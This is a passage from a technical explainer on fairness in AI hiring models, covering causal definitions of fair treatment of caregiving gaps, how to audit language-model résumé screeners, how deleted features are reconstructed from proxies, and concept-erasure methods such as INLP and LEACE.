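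There may also be a simpler way to get much the same result. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm gives both groups the same distribution of predictions, and that any algorithm that does this can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. In Rosenblatt's tests, two simple methods also outperformed three designed for counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence. The original paper had already shown that the two coincide when the background factors can be worked out exactly from a person's trait and features, but need not otherwise. Talent can't be worked out exactly from a résumé, so an employer can't assume that equal results for women and men make the model fair to each woman.

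### Splitting the penalty into routes

Both parity and counterfactual fairness treat the whole difference between groups as suspect. Nabi and Shpitser instead define discrimination as the effect of a trait along particular causal routes, known as a path-specific effect. Under this definition, sex can acceptably influence a hiring decision through skills the job requires, but not directly. Which routes are acceptable depends on the job. Failing a fitness test may be a fair reason to reject someone for construction work, even if men and women pass at different rates, but not for accounting.

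The same method can split the effect of a caregiving gap. For simplicity, suppose the score depends only on the gap and on years of experience, and let E(1) be the years the payroll applicant has with the break and E(0) the years she would have had without it. Then:

f(1, E(1)) − f(0, E(0)) = [f(1, E(1)) − f(0, E(1))] + [f(0, E(1)) − f(0, E(0))]

61 − 74 = (61 − 70) + (70 − 74)

The break lowers her score by 13 points, nine for the gap itself and four for the missing experience. The middle score, 70, is for a hypothetical applicant with no break but only six years of experience.

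A real model would have more routes, including any signals the break leaves in the text, and someone has to decide which are fair. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) uses a hiring example in which sex affects both education and hobbies, and counts only the route through education as fair. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) rejects a route through an applicant's address because an employer could not justify hiring on that basis. *PopResume* counts years of experience as a legitimate qualification, but acknowledges that other classifications are possible.

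When nobody has classified a feature as legitimate or as a proxy, a default determines whether the protected trait may affect the score through it. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes two possible defaults. The sceptical view forbids every route from the trait to the score unless it passes through a feature that someone has accepted as legitimate. The benevolent view allows every route unless it passes through a feature that someone has labelled a proxy. The sceptical view seems safer for résumés, because an employer can list the qualifications for a payroll job but could never list every phrase that hints at motherhood.

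Kilbertus and colleagues also show why deleting a proxy may not remove its effect. Deletion is enough only if the proxy does not cause any of the remaining features, and a caregiving gap reduces an applicant's experience. A model without the gap as an input would give the payroll applicant 70 at best. To cancel the whole effect of the break, the model would need the gap as an input and would have to add four points for it, two for each missing year. Whether the model should have the gap as an input therefore depends on which meaning of "ignoring" is intended.

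Past data cannot show which routes exist. The 1,000 records in the running example would look the same whether caregiving gaps caused people to write in a certain way or something else, such as their previous occupation, caused both the gaps and the writing style. Kilbertus and colleagues prove more generally that no test based only on the observed data can always tell a justified route from an unjustified one.

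### Should the missing experience count?

Whether the payroll applicant should score 70 or 74 depends on whether the route through experience is legitimate. The best argument that it is comes from comparing her with an applicant who has no gap but started working two years later, so that both have six years of experience. If the model gave the mother 74 and the late starter 70, it would be crediting her with two years of payroll work that neither of them did.

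There is also evidence that experience matters. *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, 2022) is a study of Greek teachers, whose assignment process made time out of work close to random. An extra year without formal employment lowered their students' test scores by 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that skills depreciate at a rate of 4.3% and that experience brings a return of 6.8%. By those figures, a teacher who takes a break loses some existing skill and misses the improvement another year of teaching would have brought.

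The main argument against counting experience is that it usually predicts job performance poorly. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) pooled 81 samples for *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* and found a correlation of only 0.06 between experience before hiring and later performance, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in performance. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a job, but few studies had looked at this.

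The evidence on fading skills is mixed as well. Cohen, Johnston and Lindner (2025), in *Skill Depreciation during Unemployment*, followed unemployed Germans and found no decline in a wide range of cognitive and other skills, and they found the same in a similar American dataset. Jessen, Kinne and Battisti (2026), in *Child penalties in labour market skills*, estimate that having children lowers numeracy by 0.11 standard deviations for fathers and by a further 0.07 for mothers, but find no sign that either became less suited to their occupations. These results concern general abilities, so they are compatible with the Greek study, which measured performance in one job. The payroll applicant may well have something to relearn, but a short skills test would be a better measure of that than her employment dates.

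The other objection is that women lose experience because they do most of the caring, so a model that rewards experience passes that inequality on. The strength of this objection depends partly on whether a break is a free choice. Kusner and colleagues discuss the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted women less often than men in the 1970s because women applied to more competitive courses. They consider that difference acceptable if applicants chose their courses freely. A parent who leaves work because childcare is unaffordable has much less choice.

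If an employer can show that experience improves performance in a job, it seems reasonable to count missing years against an applicant, and to count them the same for everyone. That would put the payroll applicant at 70, level with the late starter. Without such evidence, the case for deducting the four points is weak. Whether the law would accept the deduction as a business necessity is a separate question.

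A model that scores experience, a legitimate factor, can still apply part of the illegitimate penalty for a gap. Suppose the employer deletes the gap and trains the model on past callbacks. People with less experience got fewer callbacks, partly because more of them had gaps, so the model might award three points for each year of experience instead of two. The payroll applicant would then lose six points for her two missing years instead of four. The employer could avoid this by estimating the value of experience only from applicants without gaps or, better, from how well people did the job once hired.

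## Measuring the penalty in a hiring model

An auditor can measure how much a model penalises caregiving gaps by running a correspondence study on it, then repeat the study after a fix to check whether the penalty has ended. An employer cannot learn either from the model's design. These studies are much easier to run on models than on human employers, because a model can score many versions of the same applicant within minutes.

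Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tested whether an applicant's apparent race and sex affect language models' hiring recommendations. They took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, with names and pronouns that suggested a different race or sex. Eight language models then gave each version a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The same approach works for caregiving gaps, with some additions.

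### Building the résumés

The auditor starts with a set of base résumés for the job and writes each one in five versions. For the payroll applicant, they would look like this:

| Version | What the résumé shows |
|---|---|
| Employed | Six years in payroll, still in the job |
| Laid off | Six years in payroll, lost the job in a layoff two years ago |
| Caregiving gap | Six years in payroll, left two years ago to look after her children |
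| Unexplained gap | Six years in payroll, left two years ago, no reason given |
| No dates | Six years in payroll, no dates and no reason given |

Each version appears once with a woman's name and once with a man's, so each base résumé produces ten. Comparing the employed and caregiving versions measures the whole penalty for the gap. Comparing the laid-off and caregiving versions isolates the part due to caregiving rather than time away. The version without dates tests whether the format that won more callbacks from British employers also helps with a model.

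Experience has to be equal in all five versions, so the employed applicant must have started work two years later than the others. An auditor who also wants to measure the effect of the missing experience can add an employed version with eight years of experience. Every version should mention children, as in Weisshaar's experiment, or a penalty for being a parent will look like a penalty for the gap.

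The versions should also be about the same length. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, had language models choose between two copies of a résumé, one of which had an extra section on activities and interests. The models tended to prefer the longer copy, whatever ethnic background the section suggested, if any. Explaining a gap also adds text, so the versions without an explanation need a neutral line in its place.

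Many auditors now use a language model to write the résumés. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing one from a different family than the model that scores them, because a model may favour its own style. The paper also includes unqualified applicants, to test whether the system wrongly promotes some people as well as wrongly demoting others.

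Before looking at any scores, the auditor should check that the model can detect the difference between the versions. Gaebler and colleagues separately asked each model to state the applicants' race and sex, and the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time in most cases. For a caregiving gap, the auditor could ask when the applicant last worked and why she left. If the model cannot answer, an equal score may only mean that it did not detect the gap.

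### Computing the difference

The main outcome should be the one the employer acts on, usually the share of résumés above the cut-off. The scores are also worth recording because they pick up smaller effects. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the résumé every time they asked for a yes or no. If yes-or-no answers don't reveal the loss of three required qualifications, they could easily miss a penalty for a career break.

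With scores, the auditor subtracts the caregiving version's score from the employed version's for each base résumé and averages the results:

penalty = average of (employed score − caregiving score)

standard error = s / √n

Here n is the number of base résumés and s is the standard deviation of the differences. If the average difference is nine points, s is 12 and n is 130, the standard error is 1.05, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.9 to 11.1 points.

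With pass-or-fail decisions, only the pairs with different outcomes matter. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the employed version passes, and c the number in which only the caregiving version does:

penalty = (b − c) / n

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* applies this method to race. In 953 of 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5 accepted only the applicant with a distinctively white name, and in 443 it accepted only the one with a distinctively Black name, a difference of 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard check on such a difference, computes (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b and c are the two counts. The result is 186, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

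A language model can give the same résumé different scores on different calls, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so Roy and colleagues made 20 calls for each résumé. Extra calls improve the estimate less than extra résumés do, though. Suppose the penalty varies between résumés with a standard deviation of ten points, and each score varies between calls with a standard deviation of five. Scoring 130 base résumés 20 times each gives a standard error of 0.89 points, while scoring 260 once each gives 0.76 with a tenth of the calls.

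A single pair of résumés is weak evidence of a penalty. Roy and colleagues found no overall difference between two groups of Indian surnames, yet one model scored the same résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. If the payroll applicant's résumé scored 61 with the break and 70 without it, she could not be sure the break caused the difference.

### Why changing only the gap is not enough

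The audit described so far can measure the original penalty, but it cannot detect a rebuilt penalty, which is the part of the original penalty that returns through correlated signals after the model stops using the gap. Both résumés in a counterfactual pair contain the same signals, so any points the model deducts for them cancel out when the scores are compared.

The earlier example of 1,000 applicants shows how badly this can mislead. In that pool, 68% of applicants with a gap and 8% of those without one had a signal that was irrelevant to the job. The table gives the penalty that an auditor would measure in four of the models, in percentage points:

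| Model | Change only the gap | Change only the signal | Compare groups with realistic signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the gap | 10.4 | 0 | 10.4 |
| Never sees the gap, uses the signal | 0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Uses the signal, adds points for a gap | −3.8 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Sees both, uses neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the employer deletes the gap from the data, replacing the first model with the second. Applicants with gaps still score 3.7 points lower on average, so the second model reproduces more than a third of the original 10.4-point penalty. An auditor who changes only the gap will miss this and report complete success, because the penalty measured that way falls to zero.

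Gaebler and colleagues warn that changing only names in a test gives limited assurance for the same reason. When they removed names and pronouns from the teaching applications they studied, the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed.

One remedy is to change the signals too, one at a time, while keeping the gap fixed. This shows which signals the model uses, but the auditor has to think of them first, and testing them one at a time can miss weak signals that matter only in combination.

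Another option is to give the test résumés realistic combinations of signals. The auditor counts how often each phrase, job title or activity appears in past applications with and without a caregiving gap, then builds two groups of equally qualified résumés, one matching the frequencies for each kind of application. The last column of the table shows the results this would produce. Some features, such as years of experience, may be both a proxy and a qualification. The auditor has to keep such a feature equal across the two groups if the employer considers it legitimate, and let it vary if not.

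The auditor could also use real résumés from people who did and did not take a break, matched on their qualifications, with the gap hidden. Real résumés contain signals that nobody has listed. But matching is never perfect, so a difference in scores might reflect a real difference in qualifications. Constructed résumés make it easier to tell what caused a difference in scores, and real ones can show whether the constructed ones left out something important.

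Models react to almost any change in wording, which complicates whichever method the auditor chooses. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), researchers rewrote résumés without changing the applicant's competence. Even the models that were best at identifying strong candidates reversed a large fraction of their decisions. An auditor who adds phrases typical of caregivers should therefore also test rewrites unrelated to caregiving. Only a drop larger than the one the unrelated rewrites cause is evidence of a penalty.

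### How many résumés an audit needs

Audits usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the 5% significance level. If p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, the number of résumés needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Difference to detect | Pass rates | Résumés per group |
|---|---|---|
| Employed and stay-at-home mothers, Weisshaar | 15.3% and 4.9% | 130 |
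| Laid-off and stay-at-home mothers, Weisshaar | 9.7% and 4.9% | 460 |
| A rebuilt penalty of 3.7 points | 15.3% and 11.6% | 1,330 |
| Employed and explained gap, Nicks and colleagues | 35.0% and 32.8% | 7,260 |

An audit large enough to detect a penalty before a fix may be far too small to detect one afterward. With 130 résumés per group, an auditor would detect the original penalty four times out of five but the rebuilt one only about one time in seven. The other six times, the result would be "no significant difference", which an employer could easily mistake for proof that the fix worked. The confidence interval is more informative. It would extend about eight points either side of the estimate, which is too wide to rule out a penalty of 3.7.

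These numbers assume that the two groups contain different base résumés, as they might in a test with realistic signals. A test with counterfactual pairs needs a smaller sample. If the gap caused 3.7% of résumés to fail and none to pass, about 210 pairs would be enough. If it caused 5.7% to fail and 2% to pass, the auditor would need about 440 pairs.

Testing men and women separately in several jobs multiplies the comparisons, and about one in 20 will look significant by chance even if the model is fair. The auditor should choose the main comparison in advance and adjust the others for multiple testing. The second audit should also use new base résumés, particularly if the fix involved training, because a model can learn to treat the training pairs equally without treating other applicants equally.

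### What audits of language models have found

In the most relevant recent audit, *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026), Zhao, Zhou and colleagues built a hiring committee of language-model agents with roles such as recruiter and hiring manager. They gave it CVs that differed in only one respect, such as a career gap explained by family, health or a layoff. Gaps made little difference to who was hired with any of the three models they tested (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Qwen-3.5-flash). But in the agents' private assessments, GPT-5.4-mini flagged gap-related concerns for 94% of candidates with a gap and 32% of those without.

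The difference in hiring was small, but it might be much larger for an employer with one vacancy and 50 applicants. In a follow-up experiment, the same kind of committee hired 92.5% of candidates, so a candidate could make a noticeably worse impression and still get the job. On the other hand, the researchers told the agents to write the private assessments, so these are not a record of hidden reasoning, and the instruction may have encouraged the agents to look for concerns. The headline figures combine all three reasons for a gap, so they do not show whether caregiving did more harm than a layoff.

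Zhao and colleagues then repeated the audit after giving the agents different instructions. They measured unfairness with an index covering all the traits tested, where lower is better. Telling the agents to separate evidence from proxies reduced unequal suspicion from 18.4 to 7.6, but unfairness in outcomes rose from 3.8 to 11.3. A general reminder to avoid bias did not help overall. Instructions aimed at the specific problems from the first audit worked best, lowering unequal suspicion to 0.3 and unfairness in outcomes to 1.5. An employer who checked only one of these measures might have chosen the wrong fix.

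The earlier test by Veldanda and colleagues used 334 résumés from IT, teaching and construction, and its results for Claude are hard to interpret. The line they added said the applicant had been on leave for two years to care for two children "until they are old enough to begin attending nursery school". This could mean that the applicant was still on leave, so Claude may have penalised these résumés partly because of doubts about availability. The leave line also no longer made a significant difference when the models first summarised each résumé and then judged the summary, even though many summaries still mentioned the leave.

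In that study, the leave line affected GPT-3.5's answers for résumés that did not fit the job category, so the model did slightly worse than the main result suggests. The study is now mainly useful as a warning about how much the wording and the task matter.

*BiasLab* reports favourable opinions of candidates with gaps, based on 7,200 answers in 12 languages, but these opinions cannot replace a test of scoring. A model could give such an opinion whenever asked and still score the payroll applicant 61 instead of 70.

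Some evidence also comes from hiring systems in actual use. In *Bias and Discrimination Against Women and Parents in Semi-Automated Hiring Systems*, Njoto, Cheong and colleagues (2025) sent CVs to 211 American job advertisements and found that parents who had taken extended leave got fewer responses than people with uninterrupted careers. Fathers with a gap did worst, then mothers with a gap. The researchers saw only the final response, so the penalty could come from the software, the recruiters or both.

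None of these audits varied the gap together with the signals that usually accompany it. They can show that a model penalises a visible gap, but they can't rule out a penalty based on the accompanying signals.

Auditors have tested race and sex far more often than caregiving gaps. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the results for race changed over time in the same way as those for sex. The 13 models released from 2024 onwards either showed no significant difference or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 percentage points. This suggests that developers can change how a model treats a trait, and that they can overcorrect.

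Averages across a whole group may still hide a penalty. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large experiment in which five leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) changed the sex on more than 14,000 invented Mexican CVs and found that women applying to be truck drivers scored higher when presented as men, while men applying for nursing or primary teaching scored higher when presented as women. An auditor who pooled those jobs could find little difference overall. The penalty for a caregiving gap may also vary by sex and job, which is a good reason to report results for mothers and fathers separately in each job.

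### How the format of an audit can mislead

Some apparent discrimination comes from the way the auditor asks the question. Chen and Xiao tested nine open-weight models on 620 résumés that suggested different ethnic backgrounds through community activities and interests. When the models had to choose between two résumés without ties, the selection rate for a minority group appeared to be 0.39 times the rate for Anglo applicants. The four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time, and the apparent disparity vanished. When the models scored résumés one at a time, any common ethnic difference was below 0.13 points out of 100.

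Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, and they are right that it is a poor measure of how highly the models rate each group. But an employer who ranks applicants through forced choices would still get the results of those choices, even if the models' preferences were weak. The audit should therefore use the same format as the employer's system. Forced comparisons will exaggerate the bias of a system that scores applicants individually, while individual scores may hide bias in a system that compares applicants in pairs.

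The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* reports a similar contrast for sex. Models choosing between a man and a woman with matched qualifications picked the woman more often, but came closer to parity when they assessed each résumé separately. For *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), researchers asked several mid-sized open models to recommend a man or a woman for 332,044 Indian job advertisements. By contrast, these models recommended men more often, especially for better-paid jobs, according to eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools ‘Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles’* (2025). The task required the models to choose between the sexes, which résumé screening should never require.

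The order of the résumés also affects comparisons. Chen and Xiao's models overwhelmingly chose the first résumé when they could not declare a tie, whereas the four models that Roy and colleagues tested were more likely to pick the stronger résumé when it came second. If the caregiving version always came first, either order effect could be mistaken for a preference for or against caregivers. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results solves this.

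An audit in any format can miss a penalty if the model gives nearly every applicant the same result. Most of Chen and Xiao's models shortlisted every applicant, so there were no differences to measure. The auditor can avoid this by using applicants of varied quality and setting the cut-off so that the model passes about the same share as it would in practice. The choice of cut-off matters because a disparity may appear at one and not at another. In the Texas applications, GPT-3.5 gave its top rating of 5 to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to white ones, but gave white applicants a 4 or higher more often. At 3 or higher, the groups were nearly equal. An auditor could have reported any of these three results, though the estimates are imprecise.

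A cut-off also doesn't carry over from one model to another. Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions and got 53, 56, 73 and 73. The payroll applicant scored 61 and would have scored 70 without the break. Both scores would pass at the first two cut-offs and fail at the other two, so an auditor who recorded only whether she passed would miss the nine-point penalty at all four.

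## Removing the gap from the résumé or from the model

The most direct way to stop a hiring model from penalising caregiving gaps is to hide them from it. Software can delete the gap from the résumé, or engineers can erase it from the model's internal representation of the résumé. With either approach, the remaining information may still reveal the gap.

### When deletion changes nothing

Suppose an employer's model awards two points for each year of experience and deducts 4.5 for each year spent out of work to care for someone. The payroll applicant graduated eight years ago, worked for six years and spent two at home:

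score = 58 + 2 × 6 − 4.5 × 2 = 61

The employer then deletes the caregiving column and retrains the model on the same past decisions. The data still contain each applicant's graduation year and total experience. If everyone started work straight after graduating and stopped only to care for someone, subtracting experience from the years since graduation gives the exact length of the gap. The new model can therefore reach the same score with different weights:

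score = 58 + 6.5 × 6 − 4.5 × 8 = 61

The model now awards 6.5 points for each year of experience and deducts 4.5 for each year since graduation, and every applicant's score is unchanged. An engineer inspecting these weights would see nothing about caregiving, and might conclude that the model gives higher scores for experience and recent graduation.

In real careers, people also spend time out of work because they study, travel or lose their jobs, so subtraction reveals that an applicant has a gap but not why. A model trained on equal numbers of Weisshaar's laid-off and stay-at-home mothers, with the dates but without the reasons, would predict a callback rate of 7.3% for all of them, instead of 9.7% for the laid-off mothers and 4.9% for those who stayed at home. That helps the mothers who stayed at home, hurts those who lost their jobs, and keeps the penalty for being out of work.

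A stronger edit also removes the dates, as Nicks and colleagues did in a résumé format they tested with British employers. The model can then no longer calculate a gap from the dates, but it may still infer one from the total years of experience and the wording of the résumé.

### How much of the penalty returns

When the remaining information only partly reveals the gap, deleting the gap removes only part of the penalty. In the running example, a signal with no value for the job appears on 68% of résumés with a gap and 8% of the others. The table shows who gains and who loses by comparing each applicant's predicted chance of a callback before and after the employer deletes the gap and retrains the model.

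| Applicants | Model that uses the gap | Model without the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 136 with a gap and the signal | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| 64 with a gap, no signal | 4.9% | 14.5% |
| 64 with the signal, no gap | 15.3% | 8.2% |
| 736 with neither | 15.3% | 14.5% |

The new model lowers the score of everyone who has the signal by 6.24 percentage points. That includes 64 people who never took a break, whose scores fall by almost half. The 64 caregivers without the signal are not penalized. As the previous section showed, the average penalty for caregivers is still 3.7 points, or 36% of the original 10.4.

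The 36% follows from a general result for linear models. The share of the penalty that remains after the gap is deleted equals the R² of a regression that predicts the gap from the remaining features. R² is the usual measure of how well a regression fits, and it runs from 0 to 1.

To see why, let G be 1 for an applicant with a gap and 0 otherwise, and let δ be the penalty in the past decisions. If the recruiters responded to the gap and to nothing else on the résumé, then:

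past outcome = a − δG + chance

A model without G cannot subtract δG. The closest it can come is to subtract δ times Ĝ, its best linear guess at G from the features that remain:

score = a − δĜ

The rebuilt penalty is the difference this makes between the two groups' average scores:

rebuilt penalty = δ × (average Ĝ where G = 1 − average Ĝ where G = 0)

= δ × Cov(Ĝ, G) / Var(G)

= δ × Var(Ĝ) / Var(G) = δ × R²

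The second line holds because G takes only the values 0 and 1. The third holds because the errors of a least-squares guess are uncorrelated with the guess.

In the running example, R² is 0.36 and δ is 10.4 points, so 3.7 points of the penalty return. In the graduation example, R² is 1, so the whole penalty returns. The same rule explains why deleting sex worked fairly well in the first section's pool of 500 women and 500 men. Caregiving gaps predicted sex with an R² of only 0.08, so less than two points of the original 20-point difference returned.

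If some of the remaining features are real qualifications, those also raise the model's score, and the rule describes the difference on top of that. A model that can combine features in more complicated ways than a linear one will predict the gap at least as well, so the share that remains will be the same or larger.

R² describes average scores, and a cut-off can turn a small difference in averages into a large difference in pass rates. If the employer reads every application with a predicted chance above 10%, then after deletion 92% of the applicants without a gap pass, compared with 32% of the caregivers.

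In this example, deleting the signal as well would end the penalty, because nothing else predicts the gap. A real résumé may contain many weak signals. If certain phrases each appeared on 30% of résumés with a gap and 20% of those without, and were otherwise unrelated to each other, one phrase would restore less than 1% of the penalty. Ten would restore 9%, and 60 would restore 36%, as much as the single strong signal.

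Deleting everything that correlates with a trait can remove much of the data a model learns from. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) made a strict version of a standard income dataset by removing every sensitive feature and everything highly correlated with one, which left only six of 13 features. Across data on income, credit and crime, they found that models trained without sensitive features often remained biased.

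Their test for this bias could be adapted to hiring. It trains a second model to predict the trait from the same file. Software then makes small changes to a rejected person's file until the decision changes, and checks whether the prediction changes too. If the smallest edits that get the payroll applicant past the cut-off also change the prediction to "never took a break", the hiring model may be relying on stand-ins for the gap. However, adding two years of experience could have the same effect, and rewarding experience may be legitimate, so someone still has to judge the cases the test flags.

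### What anonymised résumés still reveal

The R² result applies to models trained on an employer's past decisions. A general-purpose language model has not been trained on those decisions, so a stand-in lowers the scores it gives only if the model infers the gap from the stand-in or penalizes the stand-in for some other reason. The closest experiments concern sex and ethnicity rather than caregiving gaps.

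The mildest form of deletion is to leave a trait unstated. *PopResume* tested this on résumés that gave names and home states but not sex or race. In 49 of 80 combinations of model, job, format and trait, the trait had a significant direct effect on scores, meaning one that the applicant's education, experience, name and state did not account for. Chance alone would produce about four. Because the models saw only the résumé, even a "direct" effect must have come from something in it. The researchers suggest that the models inferred the trait from details such as names or education levels. Names seem the likelier source, because the analysis merged variables with many values into broader groups and so may have missed what an individual name conveys.

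Editing that leaves the name on a résumé anonymises it only weakly, so we can learn little from this result about stricter editing. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) used résumés without names. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 versions by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with a particular sex and ethnic group. They then asked language models to guess both traits. The table shows how well Gemini 3 Flash guessed sex as more of these details appeared, measured by F1, an accuracy score on which 1 is perfect.

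| Details on the résumé | F1 for guessing sex |
|---|---|
| None | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 |
| All four, including hobbies | 0.980 |

Languages revealed nothing about sex but were enough to identify ethnicity almost perfectly. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, such as building computers for men and baking pastries for women, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less. But parents' résumés can contain equally obvious details. The "room mom" role in Tomlin's experiment, for example, would identify a mother even after software had removed the break.

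Chen and Xiao kept the declared languages the same and varied only the prose about community activities and interests. Models still identified the intended ethnic background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with faint cues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, depending on the model. So deleting a languages field would not have hidden an applicant's background.

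But as noted in the previous section, ethnic background had almost no effect on these models' scores, so a trait can be recoverable without having much effect on the scores. The scores were also very similar overall, which left little room for a penalty to appear.

Tan and colleagues did find that when 18 models scored each résumé separately, versions with male-associated details ranked above those with female-associated details in all four ethnic groups. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Tan and colleagues counted how often each group got the top score for a job. A résumé one point short of the top counts as a miss, so a difference too small to matter in an average could still decide who ties for first. Chen and Xiao also calculated top-score rates, but their estimates were too imprecise to settle the question.

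Some signals are too obscure for anyone to think of deleting. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, each combined with 40 names. They then removed the names, replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, and trained a simple word-based classifier to guess whether the original name was a man's or a woman's. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, but the classifier was right 82.5% of the time for résumés written by GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. It could hardly tell whether the original name was German or Turkish.

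The classifier needed only a few words. All three models used *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a skilled worker, more often for women. GPT-4o-mini used *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau* more often for men, and Gemini did the same with *Profi*. These words mean nearly the same thing, and an editor looking for gendered language could easily leave them all in.

The R² result gives a rough idea of how this could affect a hiring model. With equal numbers of men and women, a classifier with accuracy p has an R² of at least (2p − 1)². If an employer's past decisions penalised women and its model could use the same words as the classifier, at least 42% of the penalty would survive the editing of GPT-4o-mini's résumés, 57% for Gemini's and 12% for Qwen's. These figures assume that the same language model wrote every résumé and knew the applicant's name. As Leininger and colleagues point out, the leak does not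 show that any employer's system discriminates.

Accuracy can also make a leak look larger than it is when one group is much smaller than the other. In the running example, guesses based on the signal are right about who has a gap 87% of the time, but guessing that nobody has a gap would be right 80% of the time. R² is a better measure for an employer who wants to know how much of a penalty could return.

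### Erasing the gap inside the model

Before a language model scores a résumé, it converts the text into long lists of numbers, called its internal representation. Engineers can try to remove the gap from these numbers instead of searching the résumé for every phrase that hints at it. This method, called concept erasure, aims to prevent a given class of predictors from inferring the trait. It gives more protection when that class is broader.

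One approach, adversarial training, trains two models against each other. The hiring model learns to predict callbacks, while an adversary tries to guess the gap from the hiring model's representation. The hiring model's training minimises:

error in predicting callbacks − λ × adversary's error in guessing the gap

A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the gap. If the training succeeds, this adversary can do no better than chance, but a stronger one might still find the gap. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that adversarial removal can leave a trait recoverable.

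Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, removes information about the gap from a finished representation. Engineers train a linear predictor, which multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results, to detect the gap. They remove the direction the predictor uses, train another predictor on what is left, and repeat until the predictors fail. Each round may also remove useful information. *LEACE* (2023) reports a test in which researchers used INLP to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from a language model's representation. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a predictor could still identify parts of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

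The LEACE method introduced in that paper needed to remove only 17 dimensions for the same task. It rests on a proof that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every number in the representation has the same average in both groups:

average of x where G = 1 equals average of x where G = 0

LEACE calculates the smallest change that achieves this. It rescales the numbers so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the part correlated with the trait, and reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no trait such as a caregiving gap, it removes at most one dimension.

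The condition also guarantees that any linear hiring model using the LEACE-edited numbers will give caregivers and everyone else the same average score, at least on the data used to calculate the edit.

Parity on average does not guarantee equal treatment of equally suitable people, as a test on short biographies shows. The researchers erased gender from the biographies' representations and used these to predict each person's profession. They then measured the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised the right profession. Erasure reduced this difference from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised the difference to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement, and increased accuracy by less than one percentage point.

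### What erasure removes along with the gap

LEACE cannot tell a legitimate feature from an illegitimate one. It removes any average difference between the groups, including differences in qualifications.

Suppose a representation contained only two numbers, years of experience and whether the résumé has the signal from the running example. Caregivers average six years of experience and everyone else averages eight. After erasure, the only information left for a linear model is this combination:

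years of experience + 3⅓ if the résumé has the signal

The two groups now have the same average, because 6 + 0.68 × 3⅓ and 8 + 0.08 × 3⅓ both equal about 8.3. But the signal, a phrase with no value for the job, now adds 3⅓ years to a person's counted experience. A caregiver with six years of experience counts as having 9.3 years with the signal and six without it. People who have the signal but never took a break also get credit for 3⅓ years they did not work.

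A real representation contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the distortion would usually be spread more thinly across them. Even so, LEACE cancels the average difference in experience whether or not the employer can show that experience improves performance, and the employer may not have noticed that using it involves this choice.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear scores. Suppose 40% of caregivers and 60% of other applicants are qualified, and a model scores qualified people ten points higher than unqualified ones in both groups. The caregivers' average would then be two points lower. To make the averages equal, the model has to give caregivers two points more than other applicants with the same qualifications. The only alternatives are to separate qualified from unqualified people differently in the two groups, or not at all. This may also help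 explain the biographies, where gender and profession were closely related.

Removing a trait from a model can greatly reduce its performance when the trait is strongly associated with the qualification. He and colleagues tested LEACE on chest X-rays, where the model had to predict a collapsed lung and the trait to hide was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. They measured how often a model ranked a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one, where 0.5 is chance. Erasing the tube reduced a linear model's score from 0.907 to 0.731.

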